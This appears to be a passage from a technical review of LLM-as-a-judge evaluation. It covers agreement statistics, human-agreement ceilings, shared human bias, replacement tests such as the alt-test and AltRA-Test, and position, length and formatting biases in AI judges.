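When judges give scores instead of choices, researchers often report Pearson's correlation, *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If a judge scores every answer half a point lower than people do, its scores can still correlate perfectly with theirs.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 answers to questions with known reference answers. Three expert annotators and each judge scored every answer for accuracy, with full, half or no credit. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Han and colleagues then compared each judge's κ with each annotator to the average κ between annotators, 0.801. Only 27 of the 36 judges reached the human range. GPT-4o did not, because its κ was 0.73 despite a correlation of 0.82.

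Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-Mini-4B both had a correlation of 0.67 with the annotators' average, but their κ values, calculated against one annotator at a time, were 0.53 and 0.62. The different references may account for some of the difference between correlation and κ, but they can't explain why two judges with the same correlation have different κ values, because both were compared with the same annotators.

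*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a high correlation can hide inflated scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims that a good answer should contain. The number of claims it credited to each answer correlated at 0.92 with the correct number. But it credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they lacked and missed only 0.1% of those they contained, so nearly all its errors raised the count.

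If a judge scores every response too high by the same amount, the error cancels out when a developer only compares the scores of two responses. But if the score decides whether a response passes a threshold, the judge will pass too many.

Zhu also computed KR-20, a reliability statistic that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, so its value mostly reflects the answers being judged. κ also depends on the material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges by κ on three benchmarks, and some judges' ranks changed sharply between benchmarks.

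### Single comparisons and overall rankings

A developer choosing between two models needs the labels to identify the better model overall, even if some individual labels are wrong. Researchers test this with a rank correlation, which compares how the judge's labels rank the models with how people's labels rank them. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. Neither depends on the size of the gaps between models.

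*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured agreement at both levels on the same data. Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, and had five AI judges label each one with the answers in both orders. Nine models form 36 pairs, so each value of Kendall's τ corresponds to a number of pairs ranked in the wrong order.

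| Judge | κ with individual votes | τ with the voters' ranking | Model pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

Flash-Lite's κ looks very low next to its τ, partly because of the study's design. Han and Kim left out users' votes for a tie but allowed the judges to call one, so every tied verdict (12–22% of the total, depending on the judge) counted as a disagreement. Each comparison also had only one vote, from a user who may have chosen carelessly.

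The other reason is that random errors average out. Voters clearly favoured one model in 23 of the pairs they compared, and Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the same favourite in 22 of them. Samples of 25 verdicts were enough to identify those 22 favourites reliably, whereas eight pairs needed samples of 50 or more votes. Luna's errors didn't average out. It had a clear favourite in 14 of the 23 pairs and matched the voters in only seven of those, the number expected by chance.

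Before the study, Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8, in line with a common belief that judges rank models well even when they disagree with people on single comparisons. The median was 0.67. With nine models, τ is also too coarse to show what kind of errors a judge makes. Each judge's τ fell within the range that purely random errors would produce at its rate of agreement.

A judge can match people less often on single comparisons but estimate the overall win rate more accurately. In Elangovan and colleagues' data, people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in 53% of 38 comparisons. GPT-4's labels matched the human majority in 61% of comparisons but gave GPT-4 a 74% win rate. Claude 3 Sonnet's labels matched the majority in only 50% but gave GPT-4 a 45% win rate, much closer to the human figure. Sonnet's errors largely cancelled out, while GPT-4's tended to favour GPT-4. However, 38 comparisons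 is a small sample.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue in *JuStRank* that tests on single responses miss this kind of bias towards particular systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) likewise found that the judges with the best agreement on single comparisons were often not the best at ranking models. Rank correlation can also make a weak judge look good, because almost any judge can rank a very good model above a very bad one. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, therefore test judges on models close in capability, the kind developers usually have to compare.

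### The human ceiling and the choice of reference

An agreement rate of 78% means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. Suppose one response in every pair really is better, and each person independently picks it with probability 0.85. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. If each label comes up equally often, κ is 0.49.

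A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with a person who is right 85% of the time on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of pairs, more often than two such people agree with each other. The limit in this example is 85%, which a judge reaches by always being right. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that machines can exceed the level of human agreement, which many researchers have treated as a ceiling.

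Four judges in Han and colleagues' study agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. These judges might be more reliable than any one person, or they might follow the majority view and miss distinctions that careful people draw. Han and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. The difference was tiny, with a κ between 0.804 and 0.813 for the four judges and 0.801 for the annotators. Han and colleagues based their cutoff on the spread among just three pairs of annotators, and they excluded GPT-4.5, with a κ of 0.806, but included a judge with 0.804.

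Agreement depends on the reference as well as the judge. In the example, a majority vote of three people is right 93.9% of the time, so the judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with it on 85% of pairs. This is higher than the judge's agreement with one person only because the majority makes fewer mistakes. Comparing that 85% with the 74.5% agreement between two people would be unfair, because a fourth person would also agree with the majority more often, on 80.7% of pairs.

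*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports such a jump. Four annotators and an AI judge rated 168 images. The judge's κ with each annotator was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the average of 0.53 between annotators, but its κ with their majority was 0.73. The judge's lead is much smaller in a fairer comparison, also in the paper, where its ratings correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four people, and each person's correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. Formal replacement tests such as the alt-test and the AltRA-Test check whether a judge can stand in for one annotator.

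The result changes again when the test includes only items where people are confident, as in Lee and colleagues' figure of 78% for summaries. Elangovan and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet on about 10,000 items from MNLI, a dataset in which five people had each judged whether one sentence follows from another. Across all items, α was 0.72 between the model and the human majority and 0.70 among the people, so the model seemed to match them. On the most contested items, the model's α was 0.37 and the people's was 0.04. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's α was only 0.83.

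Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy items create an illusion of human-level judgment. If two people disagree on a two-way choice, even a random label will match one of them. On unanimous items, the gap between human-human and judge-human agreement is partly due to how agreement is measured, because people who all agree have an α of 1 by definition. The judge disagreed with a unanimous panel on 11% of items, and this is the figure that matters for those items. On a factual task like this one, most of those disagreements are probably mistakes by the judge.

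### When people make the same mistake

The arithmetic above assumes that people err independently, but they may share a bias, for instance towards longer or more confident answers. If people pick the worse response with probability 0.85 on a fifth of the pairs, and the better one with probability 0.85 on the rest, two people still agree 74.5% of the time. Agreement doesn't depend on which response they both favour, so the human agreement rate can't be used to detect the shared bias.

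Suppose that 85% of people favour the same response in each pair, and that this majority is wrong on a fifth of pairs. A judge that always picks the majority's choice then agrees with a randomly chosen person on 85% of pairs, while a judge that is always right agrees on only 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71%.

| Labeller | How often it is right | Agreement with one person | With a majority of three | With three people who all agree |
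|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 71% | 74.5% | 80.7% | 84.6% |
| Judge that copies people's lean | 80% | 85% | 93.9% | 99.5% |
| Judge that is always right | 100% | 71% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Agreement measures consistency, and here it ranks the less faithful judge higher. With these numbers, if the shared lean affects more than 15% of pairs, the perfect judge would fail a test that required it to agree with people as often as they agree with each other. κ ranks the judges in the same order because it equals 2*P*<sub>o</sub> − 1 when labels are balanced.

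The usual ways of improving the human reference labels don't help. A majority vote removes independent mistakes, but where people share a bias, it makes the wrong label almost certain. The gap between the two judges therefore grows from 14 points to more than 17. Keeping only unanimous items widens the gap to nearly 20 points, because people agree just as often when they share a bias.

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests often face this problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect old one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% because it tends to err on the same patients as the reference test. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only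 when one of them shared the reference's errors and the other didn't. The two judges in the table differ in the same way. Statisticians have methods to correct for an imperfect reference, but *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that the methods it tested performed poorly when the errors were shared.

With real labels, it is rarely possible to tell whether the judge or the human is wrong when they disagree. Han and Kim looked at 2,351 comparisons on which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all chose a winner. All three went against the human vote on 15.8% of them; the figure would have been 3.5% if their disagreements with the vote had been independent. The judges might share a bias, or the voter might have picked the answer that most readers would think worse, and Han and Kim's data can't show which. For the same reason, they conclude only that the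 preferences of Haiku and Flash-Lite are closer to those of Arena voters than the larger Claude models' preferences are, not that the two are better judges.

Asking more AI judges doesn't resolve this either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. They also found that errors were more correlated among the most accurate frontier models they tested, even those from different companies. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share.

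## How well AI labels match human labels, and when they can replace them

Reported agreement between AI judges and people ranges from perfect to no better than chance, and much of that variation comes from the question. AI judges match people best when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a reply advised the user to see a professional. They match people less well on which of two replies is better, but people also agree less with each other on that question. Low agreement may therefore be due more to the question than to the judge. Statisticians have developed replacement tests to separate these two causes by comparing the AI judge with a person who does the same task.

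### Which of two answers is better

The best-known early figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). Experts, most of them graduate students, compared different models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 chose the same answer as an expert in 85% of comparisons, and two experts chose the same answer in 81%.

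Both figures leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted its verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement drops partly because random labels match half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three. If all labels were equally common, 85% agreement without ties would be a κ of 0.70, and 66% with ties would be a κ of 0.49. The rest of the drop probably comes from the closest comparisons, many of which are excluded when ties are left out. Lee and colleagues' 78% for summaries also overstates agreement, because it covers only pairs on which the annotator felt confident.

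Dubois, Li and colleagues found agreement rates far below 85% the same year in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for testing training methods with cheap AI labels. Their AI annotators matched the majority of human annotators in 65% of comparisons, and a human annotator matched the majority of the others in 66%. Still, in both studies the AI matched people about as well as people matched each other.

That parity does not hold in general. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, compared the judgments of 11 models with human annotations from 20 datasets, together called JUDGE-BENCH. The same model could match people well on one dataset and poorly on another. They concluded that researchers should check a model against human labels before using it as an evaluator.

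Newer data show that people agree only weakly about open preferences. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gathered 20 datasets in which at least three people had labelled each item, and measured their agreement using Krippendorff's α. On MultiPref, where people judge which response is better and by how much on a five-point scale, α was 0.28. For choices between two AI-generated images, or between two web landing pages, it was 0.12, meaning that two people agree on about 56% of pairs if both options are equally popular overall. For generated videos α was 0.04, and for the naturalness of synthetic speech it was 0.01, hardly distinguishable from guessing.

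Compared with these figures, the κ of 0.30 between the best judge in Han and Kim's study and individual Arena votes looks less like a failure of the judge. But the study had only one vote per comparison, so it can't show how well voters would have agreed with each other.

### Whether an answer meets a written criterion

Developers can also give the judge a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, and ask whether a response meets each one. People agree more on such questions if the criteria are narrow enough. In DICES-350, one of the datasets that Omar and colleagues used, 123 people judged how safe each of 350 chatbot conversations was, and their agreement was low (α = 0.20).

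Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, also studied safety, but broke it into seven yes-or-no questions about how chatbots respond to people with psychosis. They took 16 patient descriptions from the clinical literature, had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite them as first-person messages, and collected a response to each message from each of four models. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, which include whether the response validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. The researchers tried the questions on three spare messages and reworded the questions that raters disagreed on.

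Two people each answered all seven questions about the 64 responses, making 448 judgments each, and their answers agreed with a κ of 0.80. They discussed each disagreement and settled on one answer. Compared with this consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a κ of 0.75, a Qwen model 0.68, and Kimi K2 0.56. A majority vote of the three models had a κ of 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

Gemini's 0.75 is not directly comparable to the human 0.80, because the human figure measures agreement between two raters, while each AI judge's figure measures its agreement with the consensus those raters reached. If the two raters conceded equally often in their discussions, each would have a κ of about 0.90 with the consensus. Even that comparison favors the raters, because they wrote the consensus themselves. A fairer one would compare a third person's answers with the consensus.

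The overall κ also hides large differences between questions. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a response failed to recommend professional help. The judges were weakest at recognising responses that embellished the delusion, where the majority vote of the three had a κ of only 0.34. Such responses are dangerous to miss. When a user believed that hostile forces were after their powers, for example, Llama told them to create "a protective barrier", which "could be a physical or metaphysical barrier".

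High agreement on a rubric doesn't show that the rubric is right. One of the seven questions marks a response down for challenging the delusion at all, yet the clinical guidelines that Reese and colleagues cite encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. A judge could apply that criterion perfectly and still penalise a helpful response. The two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so they couldn't settle whether the criterion was right. A rubric moves part of the value judgment from the labeller to whoever writes the criteria. To produce a preference label, someone must also decide how much each criterion counts when two responses fail in different ways.

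### Results from medicine

Many medical studies have compared AI judges with trained experts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 and summarised the results of those that reported one of three common measures.

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
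| Cohen's κ | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

A median κ of 0.78 is high, but it comes from ten of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish a κ. The studies also differ in their judges, tasks and experts, so the median isn't an estimate of agreement for any particular use. It also doesn't show how well the experts agreed with each other. The most common judge was GPT-4o, used in 34 studies, so the review is more informative about older models than about current ones.

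AI judges agreed with experts more on narrow factual checks than on open-ended assessments. In one study, they checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries and agreed with experts on 89% of them. In another, they agreed with experts 73% of the time on the quality of mental-health counselling. GPT-4o had a κ of 0.88 when it assessed the quality of medical images, but a correlation of only 0.48 with experts when it scored counselling responses for safety. These results come from different studies, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference.

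Agreement can also fall sharply when the material changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether medical concepts were valid, its κ with human annotators was 0.78, but it fell to 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. The first test alone would have made the judge seem reliable. The same risk arises in training as the policy's responses change.

Another judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching any one expert is a lenient criterion, so the majority figure is closer to what a developer needs when using AI labels in place of the experts' collective judgment.

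Some safety studies also test whether different AI judges lead to the same conclusion. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the responses of 26 models for flattery, false claims of human feelings and other behaviour that encourages emotional dependence. The ranking of models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced it as judge (Spearman's ρ ≥ 0.96). The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one company's judge, but people might still rank the models differently, because the three judges may share mistakes. For this reason, Huang and colleagues also checked their judge against human labels.

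### The alt-test

We can't tell from these figures whether a κ of 0.75, for instance, is high enough to stop paying people for labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test, called the alt-test, that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items that several of them have labelled.

The test leaves out each person in turn and uses the others' labels as the reference. For each item, it measures how well the AI label matches those others. With categories such as "first answer" and "second answer", the score is the share of the others who gave the same label. If *m* people labelled item *x*<sub>i</sub>, the AI's score with person *j* left out is

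$$S(f, x_i, j) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)]$$

where *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the AI's label and *h*<sub>k</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is person *k*'s. The person left out gets a score in the same way. Suppose two annotators preferred the first answer and the third preferred the second. With the third left out, an AI that preferred the first answer scores 1 and the third annotator scores 0, so the AI is closer to the others on that item.

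Over all items, let *d*<sub>j</sub> be the share on which the person was closer minus the share on which the AI was closer. Items on which they did equally well cancel out. The AI beats that person if *d*<sub>j</sub> is significantly lower than a margin ε, which allows for the money and effort that AI labels save. With *n* items, and *s*<sub>j</sub> as the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, the test statistic is

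$$t_j = \frac{d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

The test repeats this for every annotator and corrects the results for the number of comparisons. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

An AI that is as close to the other annotators as each person is can still fail on a small sample, because the test puts the burden of proof on the AI. Suppose that on 100 items the AI is closer on 15, the person is closer on 15, and they are equally close on the other 70. Then *d*<sub>j</sub> is 0, and with a margin of 0.1, *t* is −1.82 and the *p*-value is about 0.036, which would normally count as significant. But if the AI had the same result against all three annotators, the correction would require a *p*-value below about 0.027, so the AI would fail. With 200 items and the same proportions, it would pass.

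Calderon and colleagues also define a measure for comparing judges, the average advantage probability, which is the chance that the AI's label is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator's. In the example it would be 85%, because it counts the 70 items on which the two were equal. A judge can therefore score high without being better than the people it would replace.

The margin depends on who the annotators are. According to Omar and colleagues, it is 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts, because experts cost more and replacing them saves more. With a margin of 0.20 and a large enough sample, an AI would pass even if the expert beat it on 25% of items and it beat the expert on only 10%. The standard setting therefore tolerates the largest shortfall when the annotators are experts, including in medicine and law, where mistakes are among the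 most serious. For high-stakes work, however, Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the AI to beat more than half of the annotators.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with at least one of the four kinds of prompt. This shows that AI labels can sometimes replace a person's, but requiring only one success among many combinations is an easy standard. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open models of the time.

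He, Leng and colleagues published a different procedure in 2025, the Statistical Turing Test, to check whether an AI is indistinguishable from a human annotator. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the test computes α for a panel of people, then replaces each person in turn with the AI on every item and computes α again. The AI passes only if α rises or falls by no more than a margin set by the difference in agreement between two groups of people. An AI that made the panel more consistent could therefore fail. Failing such an AI makes sense in a study of how people vary, but not for a developer who wants less noisy labels.

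### AltRA-Test

Both procedures need the same people to label many of the same items. Preference datasets often don't meet this need, because a large pool of people may contribute only a few labels each, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Eleven of the 20 datasets in *ALTRA-TEST* failed to meet the requirements. Omar and colleagues designed their AltRA-Test for such data. It needs at least three human labels per item but no information about who gave them.

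1. Draw a random sample of items from the dataset, as many as it contains, allowing the same item to come up more than once.
2. For each sampled item, draw three of its human labels at random. Compute Krippendorff's α across all these panels and call it *R*<sub>h</sub>.
3. In each panel, replace one randomly chosen human label with the AI's label. Compute α again and call it *R*<sub>m</sub>.
4. Add a margin ε to the change in α.
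5. Repeat several hundred times. The AI passes if the result is above zero at the 5th percentile, which means in roughly 95% of the repeats or more.

The condition in each repeat is

$$R_m - R_h + \varepsilon > 0, \qquad \varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h)$$

*k* is the number of labels in a panel, and *k*<sub>c</sub> is the panel size for which the researchers chose *c*. Both are three in the standard version, so the fraction drops out. *c* defaults to 0.1, which lets the AI increase disagreement within the panel by up to 10%. When people's α is 0.28, as on MultiPref, the margin is 0.072, so α may fall to about 0.21. When people's α is 0.90, the margin is 0.01.

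When a panel has two people and one AI, its α understates how much the AI disagrees with people, because one of the three pairs of labels is still between two people. If the AI uses each label as often as people do, the panel's α is one third of the α between people plus two thirds of the α between the AI and a person. So if the panel's disagreement rises by 10%, the AI disagrees with a person up to 15% more than two people disagree with each other.

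The researchers chose 0.1 based on simulations in which they knew every correct label. They gave simulated people and a simulated AI different error rates, then counted how often the AI passed. With 200 items and four possible labels, an AI that made fewer errors than the people passed 98% of the time, and one that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate AI still passed 88% of the time, so they recommend using at least 100.

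The test needs more items for ordinary preference labels, because they have only two options. In simulations with two labels, an AI that was better than the people passed 82% of the time with 200 items, and less often with 100. The test was also less reliable when the AI was only slightly worse than very error-prone people. In one such setting, the AI passed 8% of the time, above the intended limit of 5%.

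### How often AI labels pass

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on the 20 datasets, using 300 items from each. Not every model can handle images, audio or video, so there were 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering, 71 of the 201 pairs passed. The researchers tried up to five kinds of prompt, and 95 pairs passed with at least one of them.

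The second count is generous because the 5% limit on false passes applies to a single test, and a model that gets five attempts on the same items has more chances to pass by luck. Counting passes from one method used throughout is fairer. Taking the majority answer from three prompts gave 83 passes, the most of any single method.

Results varied more by dataset than by model or prompt. With the default prompt, every model passed on CEBaB, where the task is to infer a star rating from a restaurant review, but none passed on Persuasion, a dataset about hate speech, one about image caption quality, or one about how lonely a writer sounds. If a pass with any prompt counts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than Gemma-3-12B, a small open model.

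Three of the datasets contain judgments like those developers want for training. MultiPref records preferences between responses, DICES-350 records how safe a conversation is, and Persuasion records how persuasive a text is on a seven-point scale. The table gives α among people, then the average α when the AI's label replaces one of three human labels, with the default prompt.

| | MultiPref | DICES-350 | Persuasion |
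|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Lowest α within the margin | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

On MultiPref, Gemini's labels raised the panel's α from 0.28 to 0.33. By the arithmetic above, Gemini's α with an individual person was about 0.35, so it agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. But at an α of 0.35, Gemini and people still often disagreed about which response was better.

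Persuasion gives the opposite result. People agreed with each other slightly more than on MultiPref, but Gemini's labels lowered the panel's α to 0.06, which implies an α of about zero between Gemini and individual people. Gemini's labels didn't reflect what the human annotators' judgments had in common. A developer who had tested Gemini only on MultiPref might have trusted it to judge persuasiveness as well.

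The test accounts for uncertainty as well as the average. On DICES-350, Qwen3-14B's average α of 0.16 was above the lowest acceptable value of 0.12, but the model failed with every prompt because its results varied too much between repeats. Only four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma-3-12B) passed with their best prompt. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 demographic groups of annotators, only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators, and Luna failed in two more groups. With 13 tests per model, some narrow failures could be due to chance.

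An AI's labels may not match people's labels even when the people agree closely with each other. On the loneliness dataset, α among people was 0.90, but including any model's labels lowered it to 0.61 or less with the default prompt. The same three people labelled every item, so they may have settled on shared conventions that the written guidelines didn't convey to the models.

In 49 of the 71 passes, the AI's labels raised α. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI was a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. They could check this on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, which has people's labels for small photographs and the correct answers. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This strongly supports the test on a task where people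 are nearly always right. Preference datasets have no correct answers to check against, and people's choices there are far less consistent.

The tests often disagree. On the nine datasets suited to both, AltRA-Test and the alt-test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. AltRA-Test passed 44 models and the alt-test passed 42, and these results give a κ of only 0.44. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine models and the alt-test passed none. On DICES-350, the alt-test passed nine, AltRA-Test four and the Statistical Turing Test two. The correct verdicts are unknown for most of these datasets, so the simulations are the main reason to prefer AltRA-Test. A developer who reports that a judge "passed" should at least say which test it passed and by what margin.

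### What a pass does not establish

An AI judge can pass AltRA-Test while contributing almost nothing when people barely agree with each other. On SOMOS, a dataset of quality ratings for synthetic speech, agreement among people (α) was 0.05, and all seven audio models passed the test with their best prompt.

This happens because the margin grows as people disagree more. Labels drawn at random have an α of zero with any person. If people's own α is below about 0.13, zero falls within the 15% allowance, so random labels are acceptable on average. The test also requires some certainty, which lowers the threshold. In the simulations, an AI that labelled at random never passed when people's α was above 0.1. It passed in 6–12% of runs when α was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62–92% when α was below 0.05.

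Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where people's α is at least 0.2. Below that level, they say, a pass may justify replacing people to cut costs, but labels from either source may not contain a useful signal. DICES-350 is right at this limit, and MultiPref is not far above it. Most of the datasets they used for preferences between generated outputs fall below it. For such comparisons, clearer questions or better-informed annotators may help more than choosing between human and AI labels.

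Passing these tests also doesn't justify replacing all human labels, as developers may want to do. The tests replace one label among several, whereas RLAIF can replace every label in the dataset with labels from a single model, whose systematic errors would not cancel out in training.

The most serious limit of any test that uses human labels as its reference is that it cannot detect errors the AI shares with the annotators. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test. They simulated it by choosing one wrong label for each item and making annotators who erred pick it half the time. When the AI had the same tendency but made fewer errors than the people overall, it passed in every run. When only the people had the tendency, an AI with fewer errors passed 91% of the time, so not sharing their bias made it slightly less likely to pass. The difference was small because most of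 the simulated people's labels were still correct. Where most people prefer the worse answer, as in the earlier example of a shared lean, even a judge that is always right can fail.

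## Systematic differences between AI and human labels

A reward model can average out a labeller's random errors, as the earlier formula showed, but it learns consistent biases. Suppose people choose the longer of two responses half the time. One labeller reverses people's choice at random in 20% of cases. Another always agrees when people choose the longer response, but also picks the longer one in 40% of the cases where people choose the shorter. Both labellers agree with people on 80% of pairs.

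When 80% of people prefer the shorter response in a pair, the noisy labeller still picks it 68% of the time, but the labeller biased towards longer responses picks it only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. A reward model trained on its labels therefore learns to score the longer response higher.

Training the policy then enlarges the lean. The policy that maximises the reward, after the penalty for drifting from its starting version, gives each response the probability

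$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Where people are evenly split between a long and a short response, the labeller that leans toward length picks the long one 70% of the time, so the long one scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. If the starting model wrote both equally often, the best policy writes the long one 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.2, where the penalty is weaker. The noisy labeller's errors don't make the policy favour long responses.

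A bias in an AI judge makes its labels differ from human ones only if people don't share that bias. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who want AI labels to match people's should correct only for differences from human preferences. If people and AI judges both like a feature, removing its influence from the AI labels widens the gap. Apart from self-preference, researchers most often discuss biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers, heavier formatting and a confident tone.

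### Order

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, isolated the effect of response order by swapping the two responses in each pair in LLMBar. This dataset has 419 pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The smallest judge they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, and four judges from MiniMax changed theirs on 12–15%.

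Which position an AI judge favours depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the effect of swapping the order of paired summaries from SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. Swapping changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. The judge chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict in 142 cases and favoured the second position much less strongly (68 cases against 38). *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favoured the first position when they compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages.

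Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, removed differences in quality by showing five judges pairs of identical responses. None favoured either position by more than four percentage points. This is probably the easiest version of the test, because a judge can detect that the responses are identical and report a tie.

People seem to have a weaker position bias than AI judges, though the evidence is thin. In comparisons of spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a bias towards the top position of −1.8 points for people, which is close to none, and +4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the first response in 58–64% of the judgments that weren't ties, on every criterion except safety. But each pair had only one annotation, in one order, so the better responses may have come first more often.

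Order bias is also the easiest bias to remove, by averaging the labels over both orders as Lee and colleagues did. For Haiku on SummEval, however, averaging would leave about 800 comparisons with labels near 50%, which carry almost no information.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more, so preferring them is not a fault in itself. To separate length from content, Soumik built 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called these ties. In another set, each pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. Each score below is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer or formatted version, minus the share on which it picked the other.

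| Judge | Lean towards the longer version | Lean towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's preference for the shorter version amounts to six pairs out of 50, so it could be chance. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut one response short, and each of the five judges picked the longer, complete response at least 88% of the time. Stronger judges also seem harder to sway with filler. When Yang and colleagues padded responses with a stock phrase, the effect on verdicts was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

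Neither experiment measured how people respond to the same changes in length. Three studies compared AI judges with people, but their results conflict on which group favors longer responses more.

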